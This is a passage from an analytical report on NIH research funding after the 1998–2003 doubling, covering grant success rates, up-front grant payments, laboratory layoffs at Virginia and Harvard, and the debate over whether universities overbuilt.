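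Zerhouni attributed it mainly to new scientists in new laboratories. Research institutions had committed an estimated $15 billion to new facilities between 1998 and 2007, compared with $3.2 billion between 1990 and 1997. R01 applications hardly changed from 1999 to 2002, then rose by 24 percent in two years, when the new buildings and recent recruits would have begun to have an effect. Zerhouni's slides, which the National Cancer Institute posted, describe demand as rising sharply just as the budget leveled off.

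But newcomers were only part of the increase. From 1998 to 2006, the number of R01 applicants who had never led a major NIH grant rose by 33 percent, from 6,161 to 8,180, while the number who had led one rose by 35 percent, from 10,978 to 14,766. Only about 40 percent of the additional applications were for R01s. The rest were for other project grants, a category that includes two-year awards for smaller projects, whose holders soon have to apply again.

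When the success rate falls, more scientists apply in a given year, even if the total number of scientists stays the same. A scientist with one four-year grant competes for a renewal every four years, while one who is rejected may apply again the next year. Between 2003 and 2007, the average number of submissions that winners of new R01 awards had made rose from 1.7 to 2.1, and the share who succeeded on their first attempt fell from 51 percent to 28 percent.

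Freeman and Van Reenen offer a simple model of why scarcity leads people to apply more. Each scientist can submit zero, one or two applications, can accept only one grant, and weighs the value of a grant against the effort of each application. If a grant is worth ten times that effort, an application is worthwhile when it raises the chance of funding by more than 10 percentage points.

| Chance per application | Chance with two applications | Gain from the second | Best choice |
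|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 9 points | Submit one |
| 60% | 84% | 24 points | Submit two |
| 8% | 15% | 7 points | Submit none |

When NIH makes fewer awards, a leading scientist whose chance of winning one falls from 90 to 60 percent starts submitting two applications. Scientists with the lowest chances stop applying, so the total number of applications could rise or fall. The economists expect that in the long run, people who fail repeatedly will leave research and fewer students will enter it. In the short run, few scientists on soft money could stop applying, because it was their only way to keep a salary and a laboratory. To them, a grant was worth far more than ten times the effort of applying.

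Larger grants made applying more attractive during the doubling and left fewer awards to win afterward. The average yearly value of a new R01 rose by 59 percent between 1997 and 2003, from $217,348 to $345,426. Stephan reports a longer rise, from $247,000 in 1998 to $388,000 in 2009, which was mostly inflation but still reduced the number of awards. A billion dollars would fund about 4,000 grants for a year at the 1998 amount and 2,600 at the 2009 amount.

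Freeman and Van Reenen write that NIH maintained the real value of its awards from 2003 to 2006, but in their own figures the size of new R01 awards rose by 4 percent, while research prices rose by about 13 percent. If NIH had raised awards in line with prices, it would have had to make even fewer of them.

### Three accounts of the success rate

Published success rates for these years seem to contradict one another. Freeman and Van Reenen describe a stable rate of roughly 25 percent during the doubling, and Stephan a fall from over 30 percent to 20 percent by 2006. Gomez Diaz, Ghaffarzadegan and Larson (2012), in *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations*, give a fall from 31 percent in 1998 to 18 percent in 2011. The figures cover different applications and periods:

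| Published figure | Applications covered | Period |
|---|---|---|
| About 25%, stable | R01s for new projects only | 1997 to 2003 |
| Over 30%, falling to 20% | All research project grants, including renewals | 1998 to 2006 |
| 31%, falling to 18% | All research project grants, including renewals | 1998 to 2011 |

Renewals explain most of the gap between 25 and 30 percent. In 2003 the success rate was 24.2 percent for new R01 projects and 49.4 percent for renewals, or 30.1 percent combined. By 2006 the rates had fallen to 16.3 and 35.0 percent, or 20.7 percent combined, so the first measure did not stay stable after the doubling either.

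The Congressional Research Service (2006) gives application success rates of 30 to 32 percent for the doubling years, 22 percent for 2005 and an estimated 19 percent for 2006. Zerhouni gives about 25 percent for 2006, but this is the share of applicants who won at least one grant. The success rate for applications that year was about 20 percent.

### Simulations of the doubling and its end

Berg built a model that predicts the success rate from NIH's budget and research prices alone. Berg assumed that all grants last four years, that their cost rises with the biomedical price index, and that they are initially spread evenly across their four years. The model also estimates the number of applications from the previous two years' budgets, so applications increase fastest shortly after budget growth slows. It reproduces the sharp fall in the success rate after 2003, and its predictions correlate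 at 0.83 with the actual rates.

That is good evidence that the main causes were commitments and delayed growth in applications. It is less impressive as a forecast, because Berg fitted the applications part to the same years it then predicts. That part also predicted large increases from 2022 that did not happen.

Gomez Diaz and colleagues attempted something more ambitious, a simulation of NIH, its applicants and Congress from 1970 to 2012. In their model, lower success rates lead scientists to write more applications and spend less time on research, and growing budgets lead universities to expect more grant income from their faculty. Support in Congress builds up in lean years and runs down after large increases. They then changed one condition at a time:

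| Change | Result compared with the simulated doubling |
|---|---|
| No doubling | Higher success rates for most of the period; about the same hours of research |
| Half as many students per grant from 1998 to 2003 | Slightly higher success rates; fewer hours of research |
| NIH saves some of the extra money for lean years | Fairly stable success rates; more research per dollar after 2009 |

The first result depends heavily on the assumption that, without the doubling, Congress would have raised NIH's budget by about 8 percent a year. At that rate, the simulated budget overtakes the budget with the doubling soon after 2009. But Congress might well have slowed NIH's growth after 2003 anyway, given the weak economy and the prospect of war. The simulation also measures research in hours worked, which is a poor guide to discoveries made, and simulated grant applications rise more smoothly than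 the real ones did.

The savings fund is the most useful of the three ideas, but NIH could not have created one by itself because, as Hur and colleagues note, it has to spend each year's budget within the year. A university could save some of its own money in good years, but not unspent NIH appropriations.

In *Magnified Effects of Changes in NIH Research Funding Levels*, Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Gomez Diaz (2012) used simpler equations and found that modest changes in funding, up or down, can have dramatic effects on researchers and students. *The Aftershock* simulates the 40 percent cut to NIH that the administration proposed in 2025, using 32 sets of data from 1995 to 2024. It compares flat funding until 2050 with a permanent cut and with a cut that Congress reverses after four years. In its preliminary results, the cut causes lasting declines in the academic workforce, basic research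 and clinical trials.

### Paying for grants up front

In 2025 NIH began paying for more grants in full at the start, which reduces the number of new grants a given budget can fund that year. ACT for NIH (2026), an advocacy group, gives the example of a four-year, $2 million grant. That sum can cover the first year of four such grants or all four years of one.

Suppose an agency has a flat budget of $400 million and normally starts 200 of these grants a year. If it switches entirely to paying up front, it still has to finish paying for its older grants:

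| Year | Owed to older grants | Left for new grants | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | $300 million | $100 million | 200 |
| Year 1 | $300 million | $100 million | 50 |
| Year 2 | $200 million | $200 million | 100 |
| Year 3 | $100 million | $300 million | 150 |
| Year 4 | $0 | $400 million | 200 |

Over three years the agency starts 300 fewer grants than usual, a year and a half's worth. After that, the number of new grants depends much less on the budget. A 10 percent cut would reduce it by 10 percent, compared with 40 percent under yearly payment, and the end of a boom would not reduce it at all. In this sense, NIH is right that the change gives it more flexibility. Berg partly accepts this argument but considers it a pretext, because the administration proposed the change along with its 40 percent budget cut. Berg adds that Congress could protect new grants during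 the switch with extra money.

NIH has only partly moved to paying grants up front. By Berg's count, grants paid this way received 16.2 percent of the money for new and renewed awards in 2024 and 30.1 percent in 2025. AAMC's *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026) uses a narrower definition and finds an increase from $960 million to $2.2 billion. Most of the increase came in the last quarter of the fiscal year, when NIH was far behind in its spending after months of delays and terminated grants.

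The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that NIH supported over 2,700 fewer projects in 2025 than in the year before, and that the number of competitive grants fell by about 15 percent. The number of scientists who won R01s fell by 24 percent, from 7,720 to 5,885, according to *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a news item from AONL, an association of nurse leaders. NIH officials said that paying for grants up front had probably contributed to the decline, but the delays and a rise in applications from early-career scientists make it hard to tell how much.

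Berg estimated that keeping up-front payments at the 2025 level in 2026 would mean about 970 fewer new and renewed grants, or roughly 10 percent fewer, than at the 2024 level. The estimate assumes equal numbers of two-year and four-year grants. By May 15, 2026, NIH had paid up front for 601 grants, compared with 162 by the same date in 2025. About 69 percent of the 601 were two-year exploratory grants, which each displace only one other grant that year, compared with three for a four-year grant.

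The president's budget request for 2027 proposes to pay for all new and renewed project grants up front. Without extra money, this would cut the number of new four-year grants by up to 75 percent, as in the first year of the switch shown in the table. The actual cut would be somewhat smaller because many grants are shorter and NIH has already paid in advance for some current grants.

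## What happened at universities after 2003

When a scientist failed to renew a grant, the technicians and postdocs paid from it were usually the first to lose their jobs. The University of Virginia cut more than 300 research jobs after nearly doubling its biomedical laboratory space. Harvard Medical School sold most of one laboratory building while it still owed money on another. These losses built up over a decade. In 2025 the federal government began to cancel grants partway through, and some laboratories emptied within about a year.

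### From a failed renewal to an empty laboratory

Scientists usually apply to renew an R01 about a year before it runs out. Even an application that succeeds on the first attempt typically takes 8 to 20 months to bring in money, according to an NIH institute's guide cited in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024). NIH takes applications three times a year, so scientists can revise a rejected one and try again, but a rejection can leave a laboratory without income for months even if the next attempt succeeds.

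Some universities cover part of this gap with bridge funding, short-term money of their own. In early 2007, Duke University's medical school started a program that offered up to $100,000 to researchers whom NIH had turned down. The Duke Chronicle reported that the school considered how applicants answered the NIH reviewers' criticisms and how likely they were to succeed on resubmission. The program therefore favored laboratories with a good chance of recovering over scientists with poor prospects, who might need support for longer.

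Even the full $100,000 would last the median laboratory with a single R01 less than seven months, since it spent $13,900 a month on pay and $900 on purchases. Tham and colleagues interviewed six scientists whose grants had lapsed, and those who mentioned bridge funding expected it to be too small to keep their staff. A grants administrator said that universities were more willing to provide bridge funding for one-time purchases, such as equipment, than for salaries.

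Medical schools also had less money to spare for research than before. In 2015 a group of deans wrote that universities added 53 cents of their own to every dollar they received for research. Much of that money came from the surplus on patient care, which was shrinking, according to University of Utah Health.

Consider again the laboratory with one average NIH grant, which pays half of the professor's $150,000 salary and $144,000 a year toward the university's shared expenses. When the grant ends, the university loses the $144,000 whatever it has promised the professor. What happens to each person depends on the appointment. Terms vary, but these are typical:

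| Appointment | When the grant ends | If no new grant arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor, full salary guarantee | University pays the missing $75,000 | University keeps paying but may reassign the laboratory |
| Tenured professor, no guarantee | University may pay for a few months | Professor keeps the post on $75,000 |
| Research-track scientist | University pays until the contract ends, or stops with the grant | Scientist loses the job |
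| Postdoc or technician | Bridge funding may pay for a few months | Postdoc or technician loses the job |
| Graduate student | Department often pays the student to teach | Department usually keeps paying, less reliably late in a PhD |

Junior staff often leave before the money runs out. One of the six scientists interviewed worked under a union contract that required six months' notice to staff if their funding was not secure. Another lost a technician who had found a new job by the time NIH renewed the grant. All six wanted a second grant, preferably another R01, so they could move salaries onto it during a gap in funding.

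Professors can go longer without grants. Susan Gerbi, a biochemist at Brown University, kept the world's only stock of a fungus fly used to study DNA replication, at a cost of $100,000 a year. By 2007 she had gone two years without federal funding and was spending her own money on the laboratory (Trapp, 2007, *Researchers decry flat NIH budgets, fear delays in treatment advances*). NIH also had to close at least 50 of its own laboratories, about 5 percent, over three or four years.

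Some researchers turned to industry for funding. At the Duke Clinical Research Institute, companies' share of research funding rose from about half to about 60 percent in three or four years. Industry funding is a more realistic option for researchers who run drug trials than for those who study fungus flies.

### Careers during the boom and after a gap in funding

When grants became harder to renew, more postdocs were in temporary posts, partly because the doubling had kept them there longer. Hur and colleagues treated the doubling as a natural experiment, comparing postdocs in biomedical fields with those in fields that depended less on NIH. Between the 1995 survey and the later ones, the average time in the current post rose by about four months in biomedical fields and fell by about two months in the others. After adjusting for age, family, institution and other differences, they estimated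 that the doubling added 5.8 months to biomedical postdocs' time in their current post.

For US citizens, the extra time was about eight months. Across all biomedical postdocs, the number of papers per person did not change measurably. Among foreign postdocs with permanent residence, the increase was about 44 percent, but that estimate comes from only 492 people. The last survey was in 2003, so the study cannot show what happened to these postdocs when funding tightened.

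Tham and colleagues studied what happened to laboratory staff when funding lapsed, using R01s that expired between 2005 and 2018 and that NIH eventually renewed. In about a fifth of cases, more than 30 days passed between the old grant and the new one, and half of those gaps lasted longer than 88 days. They used payment records from 33 universities to find everyone who worked in the laboratories, then tax records to see who employed them and what they earned. They compared staff in laboratories with a gap to staff in laboratories without one, before and after the old grant expired.

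The table shows how much a gap changed the share of people with no US earnings over the following five years:

| Group | Change in share with no US earnings (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Laboratories with one R01** | **+3.0** |
| Faculty | +0.3 (not significant) |
| Postdocs and graduate students | +6.1 |
| Other staff | +2.6 (weakly significant) |
| Born in the US | +3.5 |
| Born abroad | +1.8 (not significant) |
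| **Laboratories with several R01s** | **−0.9 (not significant)** |

Many people leave a laboratory within five years even without a funding gap. Among staff of laboratories with one R01 and no gap, the share with no US earnings rose from 4.2 to 12.3 percent. A gap made that rise nearly 40 percent larger. About half of the additional people without US earnings had left the country, judging by their absence from the 2020 census, and most of them published less than before. After a gap, staff who kept working in the US earned 20 percent less than staff of laboratories without one.

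The difference between faculty and trainees fits the terms of their appointments, since faculty often have long contracts and some university salary, while a postdoc may have neither. The result for laboratories with several R01s is also persuasive, because a hidden difference between the two sets of laboratories would probably have affected the larger ones too. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that universities could not keep staff employed through even a short gap.

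The study probably understates the damage from failed renewals, because it covers only grants that NIH eventually renewed. It also does not isolate the effect of the doubling, because some funding gaps came from late federal budgets. But each additional resubmission raised the chance of a gap by 12 percentage points, and scientists had to resubmit much more often after 2003.

### The 2009 stimulus and the 2013 cuts

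The 2009 economic stimulus act gave NIH $10.4 billion to commit by September 2010, including $8.2 billion for scientific research, according to NIH. Spread over two years, the research money added about 13 percent to NIH's regular annual budget of $30.5 billion.

Stimulus money reached some laboratories in time to prevent layoffs. Timothy Mitchison, a professor at Harvard Medical School, had warned two scientists that he would have to let them go, but a stimulus grant saved both jobs, according to White in *Stimulus Becomes a Life Line*. Junying Yuan, a cell biologist at the same school, had narrowly missed the cutoff for a regular grant. Harvard Medical School reported that stimulus money paid for part of the rejected project and saved another two jobs.

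Universities knew the relief was temporary. Siedow, an administrator at Duke, wondered "what the cliff's going to look like," according to The Duke Chronicle's *Stimulating research* (2009). A laboratory that hired people on a two-year award in 2009 had to replace the money in 2011, when other stimulus awards were also ending. NIH's regular budget had not grown enough to continue funding them.

Automatic federal spending cuts, known as sequestration, took effect in March 2013 and reduced NIH's budget by $1.55 billion, or 5 percent. NIH planned to fund about 700 fewer grants than in 2012 and to reduce payments on existing awards by about 5 percent, according to its Fogarty International Center. The cuts therefore affected scientists in the middle of a grant, most of whom had lost little in the years just after 2003.

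That October, three university associations asked 171 research universities about the effects. APLU's *Seven Months of Sequestration Already Eroding America's Research Capabilities* reports that of the 74 that replied, 70 percent had received fewer new federal grants, half had reduced the number of research positions, and 24 percent had laid people off. The associations were lobbying Congress to end the cuts, and universities with losses had more reason to reply, so the shares across all 171 may have been lower.

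An NPR analysis found that about 16 percent of the scientists who held R01 grants in 2012 had lost them by the following year. That was about 3,500 people, including 35 at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston (GBH, 2014), where NIH funding had fallen from $252 million in 2002 to $184 million in 2013. One of the 35, Robert Waterland, studied why children of obese women are more likely to become obese. His grant had run out in 2012, and he had since applied for eight others without success.

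### The University of Virginia

Virginia expanded its biomedical laboratory space late, from 233,000 square feet in 2007 to 416,000 in 2013. This was a 79 percent increase, although GBH calls it a doubling. The university's NIH funding had already peaked in 2005, at $159 million.

Harris reported for NPR that the university built two laboratory buildings for another 700 scientists and technicians. The Carter-Harrison Research Building, a project from this period, had 102,000 square feet for about 60 research teams and cost $70.7 million. The university contributed $20 million and a state bond issue $24.3 million, according to UVA Health's *UVA dedicates new Carter-Harrison Research Building*, which leaves about $26 million from donors. Gifts and state money thus paid for more than two-thirds of the construction, but not for the scientists who would work there. The university expected grants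 to cover part of the cost of its expansion.

By 2013 its NIH funding had fallen to $110 million, 31 percent below the peak. Dividing the 2005 funding by the 2007 floor space gives about $680 per square foot, compared with $264 in 2013, a fall of about 61 percent before adjusting for inflation. The figures are only a rough guide because some of the grants paid for work outside these laboratories.

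The University of Virginia eliminated more than 300 jobs in 2013 instead of filling 700 new ones. It employed about 3,400 people in research and research support, according to C-VILLE Weekly's *Research on the chopping block as UVA faces sequestration*, so it cut roughly one in eleven of those jobs. New facilities for small animals and dangerous germs were nearly unused. About 30 scientists lost their R01 grants between 2012 and 2013. Dan Burke, a biochemistry professor who had held NIH funding continuously since 1987, dismissed his laboratory staff and planned to close the laboratory.

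Sequestration accounts for some of this. Jeffrey Blank, the university's assistant vice president for research, expected it to cost the university $10 million to $12 million in federal research money. C-VILLE Weekly also put the previous year's NIH grants at $129 million, which would mean that as much as $19 million of the $49 million decline came in 2013 and at least $30 million came before the automatic cuts began.

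Each department had some bridge funding that it could give to selected projects. The state by then supplied only 10 percent of the university's funding, and administrators raised tuition to help close the gap. Tom Skalak, the vice president for research, defended the increase by arguing that undergraduates can learn by working in laboratories. He also thought Virginia had overbuilt much less than some larger institutions and private medical centers.

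Virginia's funding had nearly recovered by fiscal 2024, when it received more than $258 million from NIH and the rest of the Department of Health and Human Services, according to Virginia Magazine's *Research's new unknowns* (2025). Adjusted with the biomedical price index, the 2005 peak would be worth about $273 million in 2024. The university was therefore still about 5 percent below its peak after 19 years, even with the other health agencies included. Virginia's scientists were evidently able to win grants in the long run, though this doesn't prove that the buildings paid for themselves.

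Clear examples of universities that expanded and did well afterward are hard to find, perhaps because the press is less likely to report on laboratories that stayed full. Duke may be one. Its NIH grants rose from $350 million in fiscal 2005 to $388 million in 2006, while NIH's budget shrank slightly. But one good year is weak evidence, and Duke still needed its bridge program a few months later.

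Virginia is building again. The first phase of its Manning Institute of Biotechnology has a budget of $300 million, with $100 million from a gift, $50 million from the state and $150 million from the university, according to UVA Today. In October 2025, builders raised the last steel beam on what will be 350,000 square feet of laboratories and research space (Mather 2025, *Manning Institute Reaches Construction Milestone*). Earlier that year, the university had lost 14 federal grants to terminations, added reviews of new hires and decided to admit fewer graduate students and postdocs.

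### Harvard Medical School

Harvard Medical School's financial trouble began with the New Research Building, which opened in 2003, cost $260 million and has more than half a million square feet. Fifteen years later the building was full, with about 800 researchers using its laboratories every day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *White Coats Face Red Balance Sheets at Harvard Medical School*.

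The school found no donor to name the new laboratory. Someone who wants their name on a Harvard building usually pays about half the cost, which in this case would have been $130 million. The school had named an earlier laboratory, which cost $57 million, for Warren Alpert after he gave $20 million. In 2014 it was still offering the name of the new one for $50 million.

Jeffrey Flier, who became dean in 2007, said the school had about $500 million of debt early in his term, much of it from the New Research Building. He paid off about $170 million before he left in 2016, but the school ran deficits in nine of the ten years to 2017, when it lost $43.8 million.

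These deficits are hard to attribute to the building alone, because the 2008 financial crisis reduced the income from Harvard's endowment just as they were beginning. The school's chief financial officer traced many of its problems to that year. Interest on the remaining $330 million of debt, roughly estimated at a rate of 5 percent, would have cost $16.5 million in 2017, or 38 percent of that year's deficit. A donor who had paid for half of the building would have saved the school $6.5 million of interest a year. The endowment provided $239 million in fiscal 2024, according to Harvard Medical School, and a 10 percent fall in a payment of that size would cost the school $24 million.

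So the missing gift probably did not cause the deficits by itself. But the debt left the school less able to absorb the crash, because the school had to pay interest regardless of its other income. Flier persuaded Harvard's affiliated hospitals to contribute to the school's budget for the first time. He also recommended selling either the New Research Building or the older, smaller one next to it.

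His successor, George Daley, chose the older building. In 2018 the school sold a 99-year lease on eight of the building's eleven floors for $272.5 million, according to Harvard Magazine's *HMS real-estate deal and a busy post-presidency* (2018). The school said it would use the money to reduce its debt and invest in teaching and research. The lease covered more than 190,000 square feet of laboratories and sold for slightly more than the New Research Building had cost. The school renamed the New Research Building the Veritas Science Center in 2025, after what it described as a substantial anonymous gift (Harvard Medical School, 2025).

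### Canceled and delayed grants in 2025 and 2026

Harvard Medical School was still losing money in fiscal 2024, with an operating loss of $27 million on revenue of $898 million. Federal money made up about 30 percent of its revenue and 75 percent of its research funding. In April 2025 school leaders told staff to expect layoffs after the Trump administration froze $2.2 billion in funds for the university, according to The Harvard Crimson's *At Grim Town Hall, Harvard Medical School Leaders Tell Staff to Expect*. The government terminated about 350 grants at the medical school alone.

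Harvard had more money to draw on than most universities. It committed $250 million of its own to research, froze hiring, laid off staff and held salaries flat for many employees, according to Harvard University's *Message from the President*. Johns Hopkins and Northwestern also paid for some of their interrupted research, but university leaders told NPR they could not do so for long, KQED reported. At Harvard Medical School, part of the rescue money went to junior faculty and to students training as both physicians and scientists. Harvard told the medical school to cut its research spending by at least 20 percent by the end of the fiscal year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Harvard Medical School to cut 20% of research spending*.

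A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the government had broken the law, and Harvard has since recovered the withheld funds. The medical school had forecast an operating loss of nearly $200 million for fiscal 2026. Its federal revenue fell by 17 percent, but the shortfall was only $8 million, which it covered from reserves. Every unit on campus had cut its budget, and Daley, the school's dean, said this had meant "difficult choices about positions and people," according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Medical School Dean Outlines Strategic Plan Amid 'Destabilizing' Federal Funding Cuts* (2026).

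Across the university, Harvard's finances recovered faster than its research. Harvard ended fiscal 2026 with a small surplus, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy* (2026). Its federal research revenue fell nearly 20 percent to $506 million, but the amount of federally sponsored research fell by about a third, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard's Federal Research Revenue Fell 20 Percent in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

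Those figures include the laboratory of Sean Eddy, a computational biologist whose software scientists around the world use to compare DNA and protein sequences. Eddy had more than a dozen people working for him when NIH terminated his grant in 2025. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) reports that almost all of them had left a year later. Eddy still did not know the grant's status and had given up hope of getting it back.

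Other laboratories lost staff while waiting for decisions. Rachael Sirianni, who studies childhood brain cancer at the University of Massachusetts Chan Medical School, laid off a researcher after NIH repeatedly moved its deadlines. Her application could no longer be reviewed in time for 2026 funding. At one point in 2026, NIH had made about 2,300 new grants, roughly half as many as by the same date in 2025, according to Jeremy Berg, a former NIH institute director. The number fell partly because NIH decided to pay for more grants up front. A spokesman for NIH's parent department blamed the delays on the government shutdown and congressional Democrats, and said that timelines had returned to normal.

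These delays resemble the gaps that Tham and colleagues studied, and are likely to push out the same people, the postdocs and technicians in laboratories with one grant. The terminations differed from the losses after 2003, when NIH kept almost all of its promises to current grantees and scientists lost their funding when a renewal failed, usually with months of warning. Eddy, by contrast, lost a grant that NIH had already awarded. A second grant protects a laboratory well against a failed renewal, but much less well when the government freezes a whole university's funds.

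The terminations were also easier to reverse than the decline in NIH's purchasing power after 2003, because a court could order the government to pay Harvard what it owed. But the people who leave in the meantime may not come back. Eddy, who is 60, thinks the loss has set his work back by a decade. He would like a younger computational biologist to take over the laboratory, but he does not expect that to happen soon because of Harvard's hiring freeze.

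## Whether universities built and hired too much

In 2010 the biochemist Bruce Alberts, then editor of *Science*, warned that universities were building more laboratories than NIH could support. Three research administrators replied in 2015 that the country was short of laboratory space. Compared with 1998, universities had much less biomedical space per inflation-adjusted dollar of NIH's budget in 2003, slightly more in 2009 and about a fifth more by the mid-2020s. These figures suggest a modest national surplus, which is probably larger at weaker institutions. The case that universities expanded too much is stronger for hiring, which the administrators did not discuss.

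### The charge

Alberts's *Overbuilding Research Capacity* (2010), a one-page editorial, compared the coming glut of laboratories to the property bust of 2008. Under NIH's overhead rules, people who wanted to expand could argue that the government would eventually cover much of the cost. Institutions took out loans and built "on spec," each betting that its new faculty would outcompete faculty elsewhere for grants. Alberts cited competitions in which fewer than one application in ten succeeded as evidence that the expansion had gone too far.

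Four years later Alberts returned to the subject with three other prominent biologists, including Harold Varmus, who had called for the doubling in 1993 and was NIH's director when it began. Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014), in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, blamed a belief dating from the 1940s that research would keep growing quickly. They argued that demand for grants began to exceed supply around 1990 and that the end of the doubling made the problem worse. Professors also train far more scientists than they need to replace themselves, so the number of applicants would rise every year even if the budget held steady. They wrote that the system has "no built-in regulator" and that laboratories soon absorb any increase in funding and need another.

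Henry Bourne, the retired San Francisco professor, also thought the problem was older than the doubling. Bourne's *The writing on the wall* (2013) describes research institutions as addicted to expansion well before 2000. A second essay that year, *A recipe for mediocrity and disaster, in five axioms*, criticized the belief that bigger institutions do better science. Bourne had met two scientists at one very large institution who worked on the same experiment in the same building and did not know each other's names.

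Bourne used harsher language in *Expansion fever and soft money plague the biomedical research enterprise* (2018), accusing universities of having "recklessly overbuilt" just as the budget stopped growing. He adds that they moved much of the risk onto their scientists. In the 1970s universities paid about 75 percent of a lead scientist's salary from their own money, and they now pay much less. Bourne calculates that NIH's budget grew by only 14 percent in real terms from 1999 to 2015, but the 1999 budget was already 11 percent above the 1998 one. Counted from 1998, the gain would be about 26 percent.

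Dan Burke, the Virginia biochemist who had to dismiss his laboratory staff, called institutions "hogs to the trough" in MPR News' *US science suffering from booms and busts in funding* (2014). Brown and Guile argued in *How the American Research University Survives* (2026) that most universities' only research strategy is to collect as much federal money as possible.

### What the critics wanted to change

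The main proposals would make universities put more of their own money into any expansion.

| Proposal | Source | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions pay at least half of each lead scientist's salary | Alberts, 2010 | About 10 years |
| NIH sharply lowers the most it will contribute to a salary | Alberts, 2010 | Gradual |
| Institutions with more soft-money posts receive less overhead | Alberts, 2010 | None given |
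| Grants pay at most 90% of a lead scientist's salary, falling to 50% | Bourne, 2013 | 20 years |
| The government revises full repayment of building loans, overhead on faculty salaries, and salaries paid entirely by grants | Alberts and colleagues, 2014 | About 10 years |

Bourne's plan would lower the limit by 10 percentage points every five years. The professor in the earlier example, who earns $150,000 and draws 80 percent of it from grants, would be unaffected until the tenth year, when the limit reached 70 percent. At 50 percent, the university would pay another $58,500 a year in salary and benefits and lose $32,200 in overhead. A medical school with 100 such professors would be $9.1 million a year worse off. NIH would save the same amount, enough for about 17 more grants of average size. The rule would therefore leave the same federal money in research but make each scientist more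 expensive for the university to employ, as the critics intended.

Alberts and colleagues also wanted to slow the supply of new scientists. They proposed paying PhD students from fellowships and training grants, whose numbers the government controls, instead of from research grants. They also proposed raising postdocs' pay, limiting the number of years postdocs could spend on grant money, and having laboratories employ more permanent staff scientists. Congress would publish a five-year spending plan for research and update it every year.

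The overhead cuts the government later proposed had little in common with these plans. In 2017 the Trump administration proposed limiting overhead to 10 percent of total research costs, but Congress blocked the limit (Daniels 2018, *Knee Capping Excellence*). It would have cut overhead on the average 2018 grant of $519,000 from $144,000 to $52,000. The 15 percent rate NIH announced in 2025 would have hurt even universities that pay their professors themselves, such as Princeton. Overhead made up 27 cents of each federal research dollar Princeton received (Princeton University 2025), and a 15 percent rate would allow at most 13 cents.

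### The reply

Arthur Bienenstock, Ann Arvin and David Korn objected in *Have Universities Overbuilt Biomedical Research Facilities?* (2015) that Alberts had offered no data on whether the country had too much space. Bienenstock and Arvin oversaw research policy at Stanford, and Korn had been vice provost for research at Harvard. Universities like theirs would have lost money if the government had stopped repaying building loans. But in 2002, before the growth ended, Korn had also written about the risks of the "postdoubling" era.

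They reasoned that the need for laboratories depends mainly on how much NIH money universities win, since this determines how many researchers and instruments they must house. So they divided biomedical research space by NIH's inflation-adjusted research and training awards to universities:

| Period | Square feet per $1 million of NIH funding |
|---|---|
| 1987–1995 | Just under 7,000 |
| 2003 | About 4,300 |
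| 2011 | 5,700 |

They took 7,000 as the norm and concluded that universities still had a significant shortage in 2011 and that the building boom had met a real need. They saw no reason to change the repayment rules, because few institutions could afford to build if they had to pay the full cost of their loans. They also cited the Ebola epidemic then under way as a reason to keep enough secure space for work on dangerous pathogens.

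They acknowledged that some institutions might have overbuilt, particularly new medical schools and schools with a weak record of winning grants. They also noted that buildings under construction in 2011 might eventually turn the shortage into a surplus, and that research might come to need less space per dollar, though they found this hard to imagine.

The reply argues against a stronger proposal than the one Alberts made. It describes his plan as eliminating repayment of borrowed money, but the three specific changes he proposed in the 2010 editorial all concern salaries. On buildings, he asked only that universities commit a substantial sum that NIH would not repay. The 2014 article criticized "full reimbursement" of building loans but did not specify how much reimbursement should remain. For the $100 million building in the earlier example, with 70 percent federal use, ending repayment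 of interest altogether would cost the university $67 million over 30 years. The university would still recover $70 million for depreciation.

### Is 7,000 square feet the right norm?

Bienenstock and colleagues do not explain why the years from 1987 to 1995 should be the standard, although the ratio was steady then. Taken literally, their standard means that universities needed 115 million square feet of biomedical space in 2003, when they had 71 million. Some laboratories were surely crowded, but universities did spend the money, which should have been very hard with a shortage of that size.

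Soft money may also explain part of the fall. Suppose a university moves $60,000 of a professor's salary from its own budget to an NIH grant. NIH funding per square foot goes up, although the laboratory has no more people and does no more work. The ratio would then wrongly indicate a growing shortage of space.

The low point in 2003 mostly reflects timing. Laboratories take about five years to plan and build, so space was bound to fall behind when the budget rose so quickly. A university deciding in 2003 whether to build needed to know how much grant money would be available from 2008 on.

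The choice of price index also matters. The ratio of space to real funding rose by 33 percent between 2003 and 2011, while biomedical space in the national surveys rose by 28 percent, which implies that real funding fell by only about 4 percent. NIH's budget had already fallen by 11 percent by 2008 when adjusted with the biomedical price index, so Bienenstock and colleagues seem to have adjusted for general inflation. The biomedical index is a better guide to how much space a grant requires because it better reflects how many researchers the grant can pay for.

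The next table repeats their calculation with that index, dividing biological and medical space by NIH's whole budget in 2024 prices. The ratios are lower than theirs mainly because the whole budget is larger than the universities' share and is stated in more recent prices.

| Year | Square feet per $1 million | 1998 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1,880 | 100 |
| 2001 | 1,510 | 80 |
| 2003 | 1,410 | 75 |
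| 2005 | 1,590 | 85 |
| 2007 | 1,770 | 94 |
| 2009 | 1,930 | 103 |
| 2023 space, 2026 budget | 2,240 | 119 |

By this measure, the shortage had disappeared by 2009, though the table leaves out the temporary stimulus money, which would have delayed this by a year or two. Universities then kept adding space faster than NIH's budget grew. If 1998 is a reasonable baseline, they now have about a fifth more space than NIH funding requires.

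That is a much smaller excess than Alberts's comparison with the housing bust suggests, and some of the extra space may be in use. The surveys count all biomedical research space, including laboratories funded by companies, charities, state governments or the university itself. If funding from those sources has grown faster than NIH funding, universities need more space per NIH dollar. A count of empty benches would be better evidence than any ratio, but neither side in the dispute had one.

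### Crowded and empty laboratories

Some universities could have too much space even during a national shortage. Suppose universities have 90 million square feet and $15.8 billion of NIH money, which gives the 2011 ratio of 5,700 square feet per million dollars. If a group of weaker institutions holds 10 million square feet but only $1 billion in grants, it has 10,000 square feet per million dollars, and the others have about 5,400.

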